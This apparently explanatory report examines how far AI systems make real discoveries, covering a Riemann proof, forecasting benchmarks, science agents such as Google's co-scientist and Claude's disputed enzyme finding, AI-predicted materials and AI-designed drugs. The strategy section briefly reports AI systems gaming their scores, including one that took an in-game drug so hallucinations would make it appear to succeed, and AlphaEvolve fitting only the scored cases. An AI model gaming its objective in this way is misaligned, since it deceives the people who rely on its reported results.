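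On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force acting on it. This result is much less secure. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that two days later nobody outside the team had checked it. The team had also not released a numerical calculation on which the proof depends. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

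These results are strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, because a proof needs no laboratory and can be checked with almost no errors. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. Forecasting world events is a better test of whether the ability extends further, because nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known.

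### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. In early 2026 the superforecasters still led. On questions taken from prediction markets, the best AI system's error score was nearly 50% higher than theirs, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions. AI developers have also released much stronger models since then.

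Its objections would also apply if an AI system won. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the organizers have to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to figures matters more than judgement. New systems enter every two weeks. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the human score by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

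Luck matters so much here because each question carries little information. A common measure, the Brier score, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another is always ten percentage points off. The second scores worse by only 0.01 per question on average. When the true probability is near 50%, chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.1, ten times that average. The worse forecaster would be ahead about 22% of the time after 60 unrelated questions, and about 2% of the time after some 400.

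An AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, in the summer of 2025. That was a remarkable result against hundreds of people, but the tournament had only about 60 questions. Forecasting questions are also often related, since one war or election can decide several at once, so 60 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of unrelated questions.

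### Business and military strategy

Poker shows how much easier it is to find good strategies when a computer can simulate the problem. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at a two-player form of the game, partly by making very large bets that, as Dharna and colleagues note, top players did not then use. Luck affects poker so much that the organizers had them play 120,000 hands to be confident of the result. Libratus had prepared by playing vastly more hands against itself. A company, by contrast, can enter a new market only once, and its managers never see what would have happened if they had stayed out.

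Researchers can still run controlled trials if they have enough companies. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes a trial that gave some small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to business performance. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems. The model is now old, and because the trial compared AI advice with no such advice, it cannot show whether AI plans better than a good human consultant.

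War planners can't run a trial to find out whether an AI's strategy would work better than an expert's. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues asked 214 national-security experts to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same roles. The models' and experts' responses were often similar in general terms but differed in the specific actions chosen. Because the crisis was fictional, nobody could tell whether the models or the experts had chosen better.

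A realistic simulator would let an AI rehearse a business plan or a military campaign as AlphaZero rehearses chess, but it would not fully solve this problem. The rules of chess are complete, whereas those of a simulated market or war are somebody's guess. A system that searches hard for a high score will also find strategies that score well only because the guess is wrong. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including one that took a drug inside a video game so that the hallucinations would make it appear to have succeeded.

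The same thing can happen in mathematics when the score leaves something out. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes asking AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number *n*, but scoring it only when *n* was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best possible answer for all the perfect squares, but not for many other numbers. In some runs, it found a program that worked without identifying the principle behind it. The researchers could detect the problem immediately by running the program on the numbers between the squares. A shop that uses AI to set prices that maximize this quarter's profit would have to wait much longer to learn how many customers those prices had driven away.

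## Whether science agents find anything new

Confirming a science agent's hypothesis by experiment doesn't show that the hypothesis was new, because an idea copied from a paper the model had read will pass as easily as an original one. OpenAI had the same problem in mathematics, where GPT-5's supposed solutions to Erdős problems had already been found by other people.

Novelty also comes in degrees. One paper may contain the whole hypothesis, in which case the agent has done a literature search. It may follow from several papers that nobody has connected, as with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. Or it may need something that no paper contains. These cases are hard to tell apart when the agent is a language model, because its training text is so large that even its developers may not know whether a given idea was in it.

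### How Google's co-scientist works

Google's AI co-scientist is a team of agents built on its Gemini language model. King describes its cycle as generating, debating, ranking and refining hypotheses, and Jedlička says human experts still oversee the process.

A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between experts. Another reviews each draft for errors and checks whether anyone has already published the idea. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which the model compares two hypotheses at a time, argues the merits of each and picks a winner.

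The tournament rates hypotheses with the Elo system used in chess. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. One rated *A* should beat one rated *B* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if its win was unexpected. Other agents combine or simplify the leading hypotheses and enter the new versions in the tournament. The system also adds recurring criticisms to the instructions for the next round. Gemini does not change, so all the improvement comes from using more computing time.

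The ratings are only as reliable as the model's judgement. Google's researchers tested the system on difficult science questions and found that answers with higher ratings were more often right, but those questions had known answers. The agent that reviews novelty can recognize an old idea only if it finds a paper that describes it.

### The bacterial tails

The best-known test of the co-scientist came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His group studies stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches only to certain bacteria. One type of these DNA stretches, called cf-PICIs, makes its own heads but no tails. The researchers had found the same cf-PICIs in very different species and could not explain how they got there when each phage infects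 few species.

Their experiments eventually showed that the heads leave the cell without tails and can then join with tails from phages that infect other species. A new tail lets the element enter a new kind of bacterium. This matters to doctors because such elements can carry genes that help bacteria cause disease.

Before the group published its result, Penadés gave the co-scientist a short description of the puzzle and some background papers. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked highest was that the elements pick up tails from a wide range of phages. Penadés told the BBC that his team had spent about ten years on the problem. Surprised, he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

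*New Scientist* soon reported the objection that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same group, whose title already stated that these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The system had to drop that restriction to reach the right answer, and it may have done so by overlooking it. Penadés granted that all the pieces were already in print separately, but credited the system with putting them together. He had also told the BBC that the other four hypotheses made sense and that his laboratory was working on one it had never considered.

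Comparing two days with ten years exaggerates the system's advantage, because the researchers spent much of the decade on experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. Someone who knew the answer also chose what to include in the question, and it is hard to describe a puzzle without hinting at which facts matter. But the answer was not public, so the system can't have copied it whole. Penadés's own group had written the 2023 paper and still needed further work to reach the explanation. The test is therefore decent evidence that the co-scientist can go slightly beyond the literature, but not that it can find what experts miss, since the experts had already found the answer.

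*Cell* published the experiments and the account of the AI test in September 2025. The mechanism therefore has good support, but from the human team's laboratory work, most of which the team had finished before they tested the AI.

In Google's other early tests, the co-scientist looked for new uses for existing drugs. In one, some of the drugs it suggested slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another, a Stanford group asked it for ways to treat liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up. It suggested three kinds of target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to have this effect. Researchers had reported since the late 1990s that drugs in the class that worked best suppress the cells that produce liver scars.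 The experiment confirmed that the suggestion was sensible, but a specialist could probably have made it without help.

### Robin and a drug for the eye

In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced that its science agent Robin had found a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. The candidate was ripasudil, a drug that Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma.

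People chose the disease. Robin read the literature, listed mechanisms that might cause the disease, and ranked them. It focused on a layer of cells behind the retina that normally swallow the debris shed by the light-sensing cells. If a drug made these cells swallow more, it might protect the retina. Robin proposed a laboratory test for this and a list of drugs to try. After people ran the experiments, Robin analysed the data and used the results to suggest more drugs.

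An early success was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. A later round found ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme. Robin also proposed measuring which genes the treated cells switched on, and its analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. According to FutureHouse, Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and data figures in the main text of the paper. This is close to what Jedlička describes, where the scientist can be left only to set the goal, prompt the system and supervise it. The scientists working with Robin also had to do all the lab work.

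FutureHouse claimed that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease before. That may be true of the exact pairing of drug and disease, but similar ideas had already been published. Researchers had linked ROCK to macular degeneration by 2015, mainly in the "wet" form, in which blood vessels leak into the retina. Others had been adding the ROCK blocker Y-27632 to cultures of this same cell layer because it helped the cells grow. A specialist looking for drugs to help these cells would therefore have had good reason to try a ROCK blocker. Robin chose a particular drug for a particular purpose and added some evidence in its favour, which is useful but a smaller step than "novel treatment" suggests.

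The evidence for ripasudil comes from cells in a dish. Getting cells to swallow more debris may not slow the disease, and the drug must also reach the back of the eye in a sufficient dose. No trial of ripasudil in people with dry macular degeneration appears to have reported results. The main trials of the two drugs that American regulators approved in 2023 for the advanced form lasted one to two years, so a direct test of ripasudil would take at least that long to run.

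The same researchers later built Kosmos, which reads about 1,500 papers and runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements they checked in its reports to be accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements based on data analysis but only 58% for interpretations of the results. An original idea would most likely appear in the interpretations, where Kosmos was least reliable.

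Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts the co-scientist's validation in three biomedical areas among the year's highlights but finds that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short". It gives a reason to expect slow growth, which is that experiments are expensive and scientists are unlikely to test a machine's idea without some reason to think it will work. Scientists therefore favour ideas close to what they already believe, so the hypotheses that get confirmed may be less original than those nobody tests.

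### The enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). It said Claude had discovered the system, whose function was still unknown, "autonomously" and "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, tested whether a language model could find unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists normally look for them with software that finds relatives of a known enzyme and sorts them by features chosen in advance. The software misses unusual features that nobody thought to include, and people don't have time to look through billions of sequences.

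The agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes in about 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20, as Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an enzyme from a giant phage when it noticed evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and the repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

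People then tested whether the repeats do anything. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they checked data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA produced during a phage infection, and the repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw small RNAs again. They have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these RNAs, so the only resemblance to CRISPR shown so far is in the layout.

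A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in a giant phage called MarsHill, and an adjacent stretch of DNA that doesn't code for protein, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats in that stretch, connect them with the neighbouring gene and treat the three parts as one system.

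Many biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*. CRISPR's own repeats went unexplained for about twenty years, which supports the biologists' view. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, was more positive, calling the work "genuinely intriguing" in a quote in Anthropic's press release.

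A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more serious objection. He said that his team's work matched the new finding and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" and that the overlap went beyond two groups working on related proteins, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

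Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 data to identify the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had used Claude constantly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. He worries that later models were trained on this material, and has since moved to other companies' systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations.

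These accounts can both be true. The 2021 paper and the 2022 data were public, so two groups could have made the same finding from them without contact. In the transcripts, Claude examines the DNA directly, and Yoon and colleagues identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it less likely that Claude was simply recalling Mestre's drafts when it noticed the repeats. But something in training could still have made the model more likely to look at this family of enzymes, and outsiders can't check what the training included.

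If Mestre's drafts confirm his dates, ART was not a beyond-expert result, even if Claude had never seen his work. The agents' speed would still be impressive. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist can take weeks or months to do the kind of survey that the agents finished in a day. But people chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory work.

### What agents get wrong

Tests that count every attempt show how often agents fail, which individual successes don't. Stanford HAI collects several from 2025. On ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models scored higher than human chemists on average, though they struggled with some basic tasks. On ReplicationBench, where agents try to reproduce the results of entire astrophysics papers, leading models scored below 20%.

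| Test | Task | Best or typical AI score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperArena | Research tasks based on scientific papers | 38.8% | 83.5% |
| BixBench | Analysis of real biological data | about 17% | not given |
| UnivEarth | Questions answered from Earth-observation data | 33% | not given |
| LLM-SRBench | Finding equations that fit data | 31.5% | not given |

LLM-SRBench bears most directly on novelty. It tests whether models can discover equations rather than recall famous ones. Its problems use known laws rewritten in unfamiliar forms, along with invented laws, so memorizing textbooks helps little. The best systems still solved nearly a third of the 239 problems, so they can do more than recall known equations.

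These scores are all old for this field, and agents can go quickly from failing long tasks to completing them. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step task right 85% of the time will complete the task in about 20% of attempts. At 98% per step, it will complete the task in 82% of attempts. A moderate gain in reliability could therefore make agents good at replication quite suddenly, though replication only means reaching a result that somebody else has already published.

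A July 2026 study came closer to testing for new finds. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. The agents could not look up the unpublished answers, which makes this a cleaner test than most. But it covered only two papers, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. The result fits a pattern in which agents can do the technical work before they can be trusted to interpret it.

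Peer review makes science agents look better, but it is a weak check. The AI Scientist-v2, built by the Japanese company Sakana, wrote what Stanford HAI calls the first fully AI-generated paper to be accepted at a peer-reviewed workshop. Sakana had submitted three papers, and the workshop accepted one. Workshops at AI conferences accept a larger share of papers than the main conferences do, and reviewers spend a few hours on a paper without repeating its experiments.

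### A test for novelty

A developer who wants to convince others that an agent found something new should keep a dated record of the prompt, the papers the agent opened, the date its training data ends, and whether that data included users' unpublished drafts. Anthropic's transcripts cover what its agents did during the search, but the dispute with Mestre is about what happened before the search began. When a laboratory tests an agent on a secret result, as Penadés did, somebody who doesn't know the answer should write the question.

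People with no stake in the claim should then search the literature, including theses, patents and papers in other languages. They should look for the underlying idea as well as the exact wording. A search for ripasudil and dry macular degeneration could find nothing, while a search for ROCK and macular degeneration would find earlier work. Even a perfect search would have missed Mestre's manuscript because he had not published it, so the searchers should also ask the few groups that work on the problem about their unpublished work.

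The developer should also publish the number of proposals that failed. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which five are correct, and a quick laboratory test detects 80% of the correct ones but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. The test will confirm four correct proposals and about five wrong ones, so a confirmed proposal is more likely to be wrong than right. Readers can't work this out if the developer announces only the successes. For ART, it would help to know what happened to the other 19 candidates on the shortlist.

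Independent replication removes most of these false successes. If another laboratory repeats the test on the nine proposals that passed, with the same error rates, it will confirm about three of the correct ones and usually reject all the wrong ones, so about 93% of the confirmed proposals are correct. The second laboratory has to be independent, because a flaw in a shared method or batch of cells would produce the same false successes again.

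Mestre's unpublished work may already be a partial replication of ART. If he is right that it is the same finding, and Anthropic is right that Claude never learned of it, then two groups reached the result independently. That would make ART more likely to be real, but it would also weaken the claim that Claude found something experts had missed.

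## Whether materials predicted by AI prove real and useful

In 2023 DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Kohli comes close to counting them as discoveries before anyone has made them and found uses for them. He equates the release with about 800 years of scientific progress in a day, though he adds that someone still has to make and test the promising crystals. Many chemists think making and testing are most of the discovery, because predictions can be wrong and most compounds that chemists make are never put to use.

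A chemist can often make a sample and identify it within days or weeks, so researchers have had time since 2023 to find out how often AI predictions of new materials are correct.

### How a computer judges stability

Atoms tend to settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy. To predict whether a crystal is stable, researchers compute its energy with an approximate form of quantum mechanics called density functional theory. They then compare it with the energy of everything else the same atoms could form.

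Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, where each pure element has an energy of zero. For scale, room temperature corresponds to about 25 meV. The atoms in a proposed crystal, A₃B, could instead form a mixture with half the atoms in pure A and half in AB, which would have an average energy of −50 meV per atom. If the computed energy of A₃B is −60, breaking it up would take energy, so the crystal is predicted to be stable. If it is −40, the crystal could release energy by separating into A and AB.

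The convex hull is the set of lines that join the most stable compounds on a graph of energy against composition. A compound on the hull is predicted to be stable. A compound's distance above the hull is the energy it would release by breaking up.

The answer can change if the list omits a competing compound. Suppose A₂B also exists, at −90, but nobody has computed it. A mixture of A and A₂B with the same overall composition as A₃B averages −67.5. That is lower than A₃B's −60, so A₃B is not stable.

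Even a correct hull describes crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make most of them in hot furnaces, where heat favours less orderly arrangements. There may also be no practical way to make the crystal from the available ingredients, because a reaction can stall at another compound. But a crystal above the hull can last indefinitely if it has no easy way to rearrange itself. Diamond lasts for this reason, although it is slightly less stable than graphite.

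### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

GNoME learned to estimate these energies quickly from about 48,000 stable materials, 20,000 found by experiment and the rest by earlier computations. All 2.2 million of its structures looked stable when compared with the compounds already listed. Once DeepMind added them to the list, many displaced one another, as A₂B displaced A₃B, and about 380,000 remained on the hull.

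*From prediction to realization* notes that laboratories had made only several hundred of the millions of crystals that AI had predicted to be stable. In 2023, DeepMind counted 736 for GNoME, or about 0.2% of the 380,000 crystals it had predicted to be stable. Other scientists had made those compounds independently, which suggests that GNoME's predictions can be right but not that they led anyone to a new compound. Chemists had tried to make very few of the rest, so the low percentage is not a failure rate. According to *Beyond Structure* (2026), 2% of more than 50,000 compounds from older computational surveys had been made, a figure that is equally hard to interpret.

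Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed GNoME's list in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Many were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements unsuitable for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the method promising, but wanted to reserve the word "material" for compounds that have shown some use.

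### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds more quickly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar compounds, and another model suggests a heating temperature. If no recipe yields a sample that is more than half target compound, another program searches for a better route.

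That program avoids intermediate compounds that are almost as stable as the target, because they leave little energy to drive the last reaction. One recipe for a calcium iron phosphate stalled at intermediates with only 8 meV per atom left to release. The program found a route through a different intermediate, with 77 meV per atom left, and the yield rose by about 70%.

In November 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that some of the identifications were plainly wrong. He told VentureBeat (*AI meets materials science*) that some of the models were "utterly, completely different" from the data.

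The dispute was about X-ray patterns. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks that depend on how its atoms are arranged. To identify a sample, software adjusts a model crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones. But different crystals can produce nearly the same peaks, so a chemist also has to check whether a known compound would fit just as well.

Palgrave and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-analysed the results with colleagues. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They examined 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes and found at least one error in 35. In 18 samples the fit was too poor to support any conclusion, and three samples were compounds chemists had already reported.

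The most common error, in 24 samples, was overlooking disorder. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random. The usual energy calculations require each atom to have a definite place, so the databases list ordered versions, which can look new even when chemists have long known the disordered compound. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in fixed positions, which would have produced an extra X-ray peak. The A-Lab's sample lacked that peak and matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other targets belonged to the same family as the pigment Naples yellow, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

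Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he acknowledged that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* in January 2026, saying that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one claimed success, a compound that had been included in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive, for a corrected score of 36 out of 57.

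The two sides still use different standards. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues count that version as a known compound if someone has reported it before. The corrected result is good evidence that robots can make compounds whose recipes were not in their training data. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because the task was closer to answering questions with known answers.

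Slow reactions explained 11 of the A-Lab's 17 failures, and people later made two of these targets by regrinding the powder and heating it further. The computed energies were probably wrong in three cases. One of these targets kept turning into a well-known lanthanum manganese oxide, whose computed energy was 120 meV above the hull even though chemists make it routinely.

### MatterGen and a compound from 1971

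GNoME generates candidates and then filters them, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals to meet a user's requirements. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually adjusts their positions and the shape of the repeating unit until it has a plausible crystal (*AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices*, 2026). Zeni, Pinsler and Zügner (2023) report in *MatterGen* that the model's structures were more than twice as likely to be both new and stable as those from earlier generators. They could also specify several properties at once, such as strong magnetism without hard-to-obtain elements.

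Designing materials to order helps because the most stable crystal is not always the useful one. One form of hafnium oxide keeps an electric polarization that a voltage can reverse, which makes it attractive for computer memory, but it is about 50 meV per atom less stable than the ordinary form. Researchers using MatterGen on such oxides therefore asked for crystals about 100 meV above the hull, which a search for stable compounds would have excluded.

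MatterGen's developers showcased a tantalum chromium oxide, TaCr₂O₆, when *Nature* published the model in January 2025. The model had designed the oxide to resist compression, and a laboratory had then made it. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the material was not new. The sample had tantalum and chromium mixed at random, in the same structure as a compound first reported in 1971 with equal parts of the two metals. That compound was in the collection the developers used to check for novelty, and MatterGen's training data included three ordered versions of it.

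The new sample was supposed to contain one part tantalum to two parts chromium. But the developers' X-ray analysis assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. When Juelsholt corrected this, he got 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the old compound's proportions than to the intended ones. He acknowledges that his figures may also be inaccurate, because the developers did not describe their instrument in detail.

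He also grants that nobody had reported the design's exact proportions. But the ratio of the two metals can vary continuously, so a program could propose any number of "new" compounds of this kind. A search for an exact match misses close variants, as it does with a science agent's hypotheses. An unreported ratio would still matter if it improved the material, but the developers measured a resistance to compression of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound. A single case can't show how often MatterGen repeats known materials, though the developers chose to present this one.

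### Thirty-four predictions in an arc furnace

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, X-rayed the results and reported every failure.

Eight targets formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal of the same composition, and other chemists had already reported three of the eight. Only three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new compounds in a predicted structure. Ten others were disordered or indistinguishable from a disordered version, and 11 separated into several compounds, mostly known ones. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one of the databases, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

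Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their results with earlier tests, including those led by Gautier, Narayan and Prein.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Formed | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein | 16 | 7 | at most 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

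Gautier's team did best, in 2015, before any of the AI systems described here existed. They kept to one family of compounds that chemists understand well and chose targets that they calculated to be far lower in energy than the competing mixtures. Their success suggests that expert choice of targets can matter more than the number of candidates predicted.

Software may be able to supply some of that judgement. Eleven of the 34 targets passed three checks: a narrow model predicted little disorder from the formula alone, one of the databases put the compound below its competitors, and in a simulation, the atoms' vibrations did not pull the crystal apart. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. However, the researchers identified these checks from the same 34 results, so the rule still needs to be tested on new targets.

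Three new compounds in 34 attempts is about 9%. If the same rate held for GNoME's 380,000 crystals, which is far from certain, more than 30,000 of them would be new compounds. At the pace of its 17-day run, one A-Lab would need about 310 years to try all 380,000. Better filters would therefore be very useful, even if they discarded some good candidates.

### From a new compound to a useful one

A compound that has been made may still have no known use. Di Gianluca and colleagues report the structures of their three new compounds but no application, and at least half the atoms in each are platinum, which would make any product expensive. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory got further in January 2024. They used AI to narrow 32 million candidates for a battery electrolyte to 18, made one that replaces some of the lithium with sodium, and built a test battery that lit a bulb.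 But manufacturers also need a material that they can produce cheaply in bulk and that lasts for years.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had seemed to show AI already having a large effect in industry, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by an MIT doctoral student in economics, had appeared in November 2024. It described an AI tool that a large American company had supposedly introduced to more than 1,000 scientists in random order. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The 44% figure is therefore no evidence either way about the tool's real effect.

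Automated laboratories have clearer results when they improve materials that people already know how to make. Rainbow used four robotic modules to run 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny particles that emit light of a particular colour. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that it tuned their brightness and colour purity for six target colours, then scaled up production 30-fold. In a four-day experiment described in *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, operators gave a system called ScatterLab the X-ray pattern they wanted, and it searched for a recipe for gold nanoparticles that would match. Unlike GNoME, which relies on computed energies, both systems learn from measurements of what they made. But people supplied the kind of material and the goal, and the systems optimized the recipe.

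*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that such tools have not yet changed the overall pace of discovery much, partly because published recipes have gaps. The paper also credits uniformly collected experimental data for an earlier success in finding new superconductors. New companies are trying to produce such data themselves. Periodic Labs, whose co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, raised $300 million in September 2025 to build automated laboratories and train its models on their experiments, including the failed ones.

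## Whether drugs found with AI do better in patients

Drugs found with AI are further along in development than most AI-predicted materials. Companies have tested dozens of them in people, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to rule on one in early 2027. A placebo-controlled trial can show that a drug works, but not how much AI contributed to its success.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

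AI can pick a drug's target (usually a protein to block), design a molecule that blocks it, or find a new use for an existing drug. There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at programmes from small companies with verified AI involvement. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target biologists already knew. A smaller share used it to find the target, and a handful did both. Choosing a target means judging what drives a disease, which is where experts are most often wrong.

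Zasocitinib, the drug now before the FDA, shows why the label matters. It is a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. Trade journalists and a medical review, *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, call it "AI-designed". But Graham Heap, who leads the programme at the drug maker Takeda, says in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* that chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics designed the molecule, using software from the company Schrödinger to predict how well each version would fit its target. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning.

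A simulation of this kind calculates how strongly a molecule binds from the forces between atoms. It is slow, so chemists can simulate some of the molecules, train a model on the results and use the model to estimate the rest. An error of one kilocalorie per mole, which is common even in good simulations, changes the predicted strength about fivefold, so chemists still have to make and test the best candidates. The hard part with TYK2 was to avoid also blocking its close relative JAK1, because blocking JAK1 can cause serious side effects. Heap says that in the laboratory zasocitinib binds 1.7 million times as strongly to TYK2 as to JAK1, compared with 87 times for Sotyktu, a rival pill.

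In two Phase III trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib improved by at least 90% within 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo and about 16% on an older pill, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In a later trial against Sotyktu, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate with Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

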